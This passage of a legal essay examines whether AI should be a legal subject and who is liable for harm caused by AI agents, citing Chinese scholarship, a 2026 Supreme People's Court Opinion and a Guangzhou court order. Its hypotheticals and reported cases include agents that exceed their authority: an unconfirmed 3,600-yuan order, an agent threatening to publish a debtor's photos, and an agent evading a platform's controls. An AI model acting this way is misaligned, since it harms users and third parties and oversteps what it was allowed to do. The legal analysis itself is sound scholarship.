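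Treating the robot as an agent would change less than Guo's example suggests. If the woman had told the robot to spend no more than 200 yuan and it spent 600, ordinary agency rules would let her refuse the order, unless the seller had good reason to think the robot had authority to place it. But if she had set no limit and merely disliked the price, which seems closer to Guo's example, the robot would have acted within its authority and she would have to pay, just as she would if it were an object.

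Some of the savings also come at the seller's expense. When she refuses the 600-yuan order, the seller loses a sale and perhaps the delivery cost. It could claim compensation from the robot, but only if someone has given the robot money. Careful sellers would therefore check each robot's authority before accepting an order, which is also a transaction cost. A spending limit that the seller's website can read would give her most of the protection without creating a new legal subject. Chesterman likewise thinks existing law can deal with mistakes by automated contracting systems, even if their autonomy makes it harder to apply.

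Besides arguing from usefulness, Guo draws on Marx to say that a subject with value of its own has freedom, purposes and responsibility. Guo admits that present systems show some freedom, little purpose and no clear responsibility, but treats this as temporary and says that responsibility depends on the law giving electronic persons property and a basis for liability. The law would then have to create one of the qualities that are supposed to justify the status. In Chesterman's terms, Guo has mixed an inherent argument with an instrumental one, and the inherent argument works only if the instrumental one succeeds first.

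Guo and the experts who wrote to the Commission disagree most sharply about developers. A self-driving car may have to choose between protecting its passengers and protecting pedestrians, and Guo thinks that blaming its designers for every such choice would trap them in endless liability. Guo argues that the electronic person should answer for its own decisions unless the designers are at fault. Guo expects that limiting the liability of the people behind an electronic person would encourage AI development, but the experts feared it would let manufacturers avoid responsibility.

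A later Chinese proposal, *人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探*, would add rules for creating and ending AI subjects and for their property, supervisors and liability, something like a company law for AI. These rules could prevent some of the abuses that Chesterman describes, but only by recreating, for each system, the kind of human supervision that the delivery company already has to provide.

### Status as a social choice

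David Gunkel draws on the history of the word "person", which comes from the Latin *persona*, a mask or role. Wang explains that Gunkel takes this as evidence that society has always assigned personhood as a status. Companies fit his account, since they are legal persons but not conscious. Whether to give robots legal personality is therefore, in principle, a legal choice.

Gunkel thinks robots fit neither the category of person nor that of thing, and that people should rethink both categories. He does not conclude that legislatures should make robots persons, and he rejects a compromise that would adapt the old law of slavery to create a third class between persons and things. One critic complains that he declares a deadlock on legal personality, the most practical question, and never defines a robot.

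Slavery is a difficult case for the view that personhood is only a status that society assigns. Slave-owning societies refused personhood to human beings who should have had it. Calling that wrong requires a basis for personhood other than society's decision to grant it. Human beings have such a basis, while companies can be legal persons without one. The history of companies therefore shows that a legislature is free to grant AI personhood, but it gives no reason to think that withholding it wrongs anyone.

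The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza made an inherent argument in 2015 that does not depend on companies. They argued that if people ever make an AI that does not differ from human beings in any morally relevant way, it should receive similar treatment, and its makers would owe it more than they owe a stranger. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson had taken the opposite position in 2010. She argued that people should own robots outright because they design the robots' goals and behaviour, and that treating robots as people would degrade real people. Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk objected in 2020 that the debate draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as the low-paid workers who label its data.

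If legal status is a choice, a legislature can refuse it in advance. Wang reports that American states are passing laws to deny it to AI. These laws are consistent with Gunkel's account of how personhood arises, because they too are decisions by a society about whom to recognise. They would stop a manufacturer from naming its robot as the party liable for a broken ankle, but they do not by themselves make the manufacturer pay.

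A bill introduced in Illinois in February 2026 would protect the developer of an advanced AI model from civil damages even if the model caused more than a hundred deaths or injuries or over a billion dollars in losses. To qualify, the developer must have published its safety procedures beforehand and must not have acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The bill would give developers much of the protection that critics of the electronic person feared, while leaving the AI a legal object.

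## AI as an object in law: Chinese disputes of 2026

Treating AI as a legal object leaves open who pays when it causes harm. Lawyers can treat an AI system as a product, whose maker is responsible for its defects, or as a tool, whose user is responsible for what it does. They can also treat it as a hazard that the state should regulate before it hurts anyone.

*人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应* ("The Challenge of AI Damage to Traditional Tort Law", 2020) takes the product view and proposes making designers liable without proof of fault. Because victims can rarely prove that a design was defective, designers would have to prove that it was not. *论算法的私法调整进路* ("How Private Law Should Regulate Algorithms", 2024) is closer to the instrument view. It argues that people who use an algorithm choose it as a rule for making decisions and build it into their declaration of intent, the expression of will that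 forms a contract.

Su Yu analyses regulation under uncertainty in *风险预防原则的结构化阐释* ("A Structured Account of the Precautionary Principle"). Su divides the principle into an expected harm, uncertainty about it, a preventive measure and a way of proving the case. Su wants such measures to have clear legal authority and to be proportionate to the level or probability of the risk. *中國人工智能立法* ("AI Legislation in China", 2026) warns against building an AI statute around a list of risks, since this treats very different systems as alike. It traces many of the risks to a mismatch between a system's capability and its intelligence. An example would be an agent that can transfer all the money out of a bank account but misreads a simple list.

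### The Supreme People's Court's Opinion

China has no dedicated AI statute, so its courts decide AI disputes under the Civil Code and other existing laws. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article Opinion on how to do this. Sun Haoliang, vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, calls it the first systematic set of rules on AI cases from China's highest court. In his commentary, he mentions no article on AI's legal status, and the duties of care he describes all fall on developers, service providers and users.

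Under Article 3, a defendant is liable only if at fault, unless a statute presumes fault or imposes liability without it. In judging fault, courts consider:

- the setting in which the system operates;
- how autonomous it is;
- how transparent the technology and the information about it are;
- the potential risk and how widely it could spread;
- whether it was technically possible to prevent the harm.

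Supporters of AI personhood often cite autonomy as a reason to hold the system itself responsible. Under the Opinion, a court considers autonomy when deciding how careful the people behind the system should have been. A company that lets software act alone has more reason to supervise it, but can also argue more plausibly that nobody could have foreseen what it did.

The Opinion applies product liability to AI in physical goods, such as self-driving cars. A manufacturer can then be liable for a defect even if it took care. Courts decide whether there was a defect by considering the product's nature and purpose, its ability to learn by itself and how much control the user had. Generative AI remains under fault liability, even in medicine and finance, where the provider must take more care. The woman with the broken ankle would have to prove a defect in the delivery robot, while a patient misled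 by a chatbot would have to prove that someone was careless.

Several Chinese localities had already made rules for self-driving cars. *地方法规自动驾驶汽车交通事故责任规则比较研究*, a 2025 comparison of these rules, distinguishes "the person's liability", which applies when the automated driving system is off, from "the car's liability", which applies when it is on. The study would handle the second kind of case mainly through product liability, which falls on manufacturers and sellers, rather than by treating the car as a legal subject.

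Hong Wu, in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, defends fault as the general rule and opposes both wider product liability and legal status for AI. Wu argues that calling an activity "high-risk" is not enough to justify strict liability (liability without fault). This directly challenges the 2020 proposal on designers. The Opinion takes a middle course by making liability stricter for machines that can run people over but not for software that gives bad advice.

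Sun says the court's method is to translate old rules for new settings. Under the Civil Code, for example, a platform notified that a user has uploaded infringing material must take measures such as deleting it. A chatbot produces the material on request, so the victim may have no web address to report. The Opinion no longer requires an address, and the provider may have to stop generating the material and block the prompts that produce it. This approach resembles Chen Jinghui's argument that cameras and networks created new ways to invade privacy without creating a new right.

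### The Guangzhou agent case

The Guangzhou Internet Court had already heard a case centred on an AI agent in April 2026. An online platform had brought an unfair competition claim against a technology company, and the court treated the case as a demonstration hearing. Xie Silin and Zhao Peng reported on it for the newspaper *Time Weekly* in *当AI开始替你决策，犯错了谁担责？* ("When AI Starts Deciding for You, Who Is Responsible for Its Mistakes?", 2026), without naming either party.

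The company had developed a conversational AI program and released it as open source. The program used the phone's accessibility service, which lets software read the screen and press buttons for people who have difficulty doing so. This allowed it to imitate a human user and bypass the platform's technical controls.

The court ordered the company to stop offering the program for download, stop using the accessibility service to evade the platform's controls, and delete its tutorials on evading them. According to the report, the court held that a third-party app needs authorisation from both the platform and the user. The report calls the decision a 裁定 (a court order, as distinct from a final judgment) and mentions no damages.

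Although the program pressed the buttons, the court made the order against the company because the company had built and distributed it. The court did not need a theory of AI personhood to decide this. The requirement of double authorisation also limits the instrument view. A user may let an agent act for her, but she cannot authorise it to enter somebody else's system on terms the owner has refused.

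Enforcement is harder because people who already have the open-source code can keep running it or publish modified versions, even if the company takes down its own download page. The platform might then have to pursue many users and developers, some of whom it could not identify. Making the program a legal subject would not help much, since the platform would still need to find whoever controlled each copy.

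### An order for forty boxes of lychees

Unlike the Guangzhou platform, a user whose agent makes a mistake has usually given the agent permission to act. Suppose a woman tells the agent on her phone to order a box of lychees for an office party and mentions that forty people are coming. The agent orders forty boxes at 90 yuan each and pays 3,600 yuan from her account without asking her, and she finds out when the courier arrives. The usual right to return online purchases within seven days does not cover fresh fruit.

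The contract is between the woman and the seller. The agent cannot be a party because it is not a legal subject, and the company that provides it was not buying the lychees. If the algorithm is part of her declaration of intent, the order is hers, even though she never saw the quantity. The seller had no reason to suspect a mistake, since people order forty boxes of fruit for parties.

The Civil Code allows a court to cancel a contract made under a serious misunderstanding, and she could argue that the quantity was such a misunderstanding. But she would have to return the fruit or its value, and might have to compensate the seller if the mistake was her fault. Once the lychees have spoiled, cancelling may save her very little. She would do better to claim the money from the agent's provider, under her contract with the provider or for the provider's carelessness.

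Zhong Chun, a legal scholar at Jinan University whom Xie and Zhao interviewed, would divide responsibility according to each party's control, duty of care, benefit from the risk and actual fault. Users would be responsible for deliberate or plainly improper instructions, but ordinary users should not bear the risk of model defects they could hardly detect. The underlying model's developer would be responsible for known serious defects and for giving adequate warnings. The agent's provider would often have the most direct responsibility, because it decides whether the agent can make payments and when the agent must ask for confirmation.

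On these facts the provider looks careless. It could easily have shown her the quantity and price before payment, and under Article 3 fault depends partly on whether prevention was feasible. Her clumsy wording might reduce what she recovers, but she did ask for one box. If the provider refuses without good reason to hand over the agent's records, the Opinion allows the court to presume that her account of them is true.

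If the provider did ask and she pressed "confirm" without reading the screen, she would probably bear the loss herself. If the agent instead displayed one box but ordered forty because of a bug that no reasonable testing would have found, and nobody was careless, a claim based on fault would fail. She would still be 3,600 yuan short unless the provider had agreed by contract to cover such errors. Product liability would help her only if a court extended it to software without a physical form.

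She therefore bears the loss herself, because nobody has to compensate her. The same often happens in cases without AI, since fault liability leaves people to bear the cost of accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented. If a legislature wants her to be compensated, it can require the provider to pay or to carry insurance, as with the delivery robot, without making the agent a legal subject.

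Proof becomes harder when several agents are involved. Suppose the seller's agent offered a discount for forty boxes, the woman's agent accepted, and a third agent, run by her bank, approved the payment. Zhong warns that every link in such a system may be flawed while no one can see the whole. He still would not make a company share liability merely because it supplied some of the technology. But if the woman has to prove which company was at fault, she may recover nothing even though one of them was careless. The 2020 proposal to shift the burden of proof is more persuasive in such a case, although it would apply only to designers and design defects.

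### Does autonomy leave a gap?

Some scholars think agents require more than adjustments to the rules of proof. *算法僭越的归位治理* (2024) argues that algorithms that overstep their role blur the line between subject and object, so that risks can escape liability. It proposes identifying the people hidden behind the algorithm. Ji Weidong (2026), in *智能体治理的复杂性与法律驾驭* ("The Complexity of Governing AI Agents"), describes the move from chatbots to agents as a leap from passive tool to acting subject (行为主体). Ji expects interacting agents to produce effects that nobody can predict, and calls for special legislation on agents.

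An acting subject in this sense need not be a legal subject. Wu Yisen uses the same Chinese term in proposing to separate acting from criminal responsibility. Wu thinks the two usual approaches have limits, since scholars who would make AI criminally responsible cannot say when their theory should start to apply, and those who treat AI as an instrument of crime cannot fully account for its autonomy.

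Suppose a man tells an AI agent to recover a debt by sending polite reminders, and the agent threatens to publish the debtor's private photographs. The man did not intend a threat, so it would be odd to treat him as if he had written it. Wu's approach would treat this as a case with several participants. A court could then apply the existing doctrine on an offender who goes beyond the agreed plan, and separately consider whether the man or the provider failed to supervise the agent. Wu says that under current law, those behind the AI must bear vicarious liability, or liability for another's acts.

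Civil law makes employers liable for their employees' mistakes, but this kind of vicarious liability is hard to justify in criminal law, which normally punishes people for their own guilt. Chinese law also punishes negligence only where a statute provides for it, and extortion requires intent. If the man and the provider were merely careless, perhaps nobody committed extortion. Wu's analysis describes this outcome more accurately than the instrument view, but it doesn't identify an offender. The debtor could still sue the man or the provider for carelessness.

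Wu's requirement of autonomous awareness also conflicts with Ye Liangfang's denial that AI can be conscious. Mei Xiaying (2025), in *人工智能立法的基本问题* ("Fundamental Issues of AI Legislation"), regards AI's self-awareness as an illusion and wants humans to stay in charge of their relations with machines. If they are right, no current system qualifies as an actor in Wu's sense. A test based only on what the agent did would be easier to apply, but it would abandon part of Wu's reason for treating the agent as more than an instrument.

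Mei considers a unified AI statute premature, and Zhong sees no hurry for a comprehensive law on agents. Pan Weijiang answers the gap objection by arguing that AI should remain an object under product liability for now, so his position is also partly about timing. Beijing News reported that he wants decisions about AI's status to consider both safety and development.

Pan's approach may protect the woman with the lychees better than the Opinion does. If product liability covered agents without a physical form, she could recover damages for a hidden defect without proving that the provider was careless. This approach would work less well where each agent functioned as designed and the loss came from their interaction. Pan thinks legal subjects exist mainly to settle who is responsible, so persistent failures of this kind could be a reason to reconsider AI's status, if treating AI as a legal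 subject would settle responsibility better than a rule making providers pay.

In writing on privacy, Chen Jinghui asks what value a law protects, whereas Pan asks what a legal category does. By Chen's standard, settling who is responsible would not be enough to justify making AI a legal subject. Pan could answer that settling responsibility helps injured people obtain compensation, but he would then have to show that they would get more from the machine than from the company that sold it.
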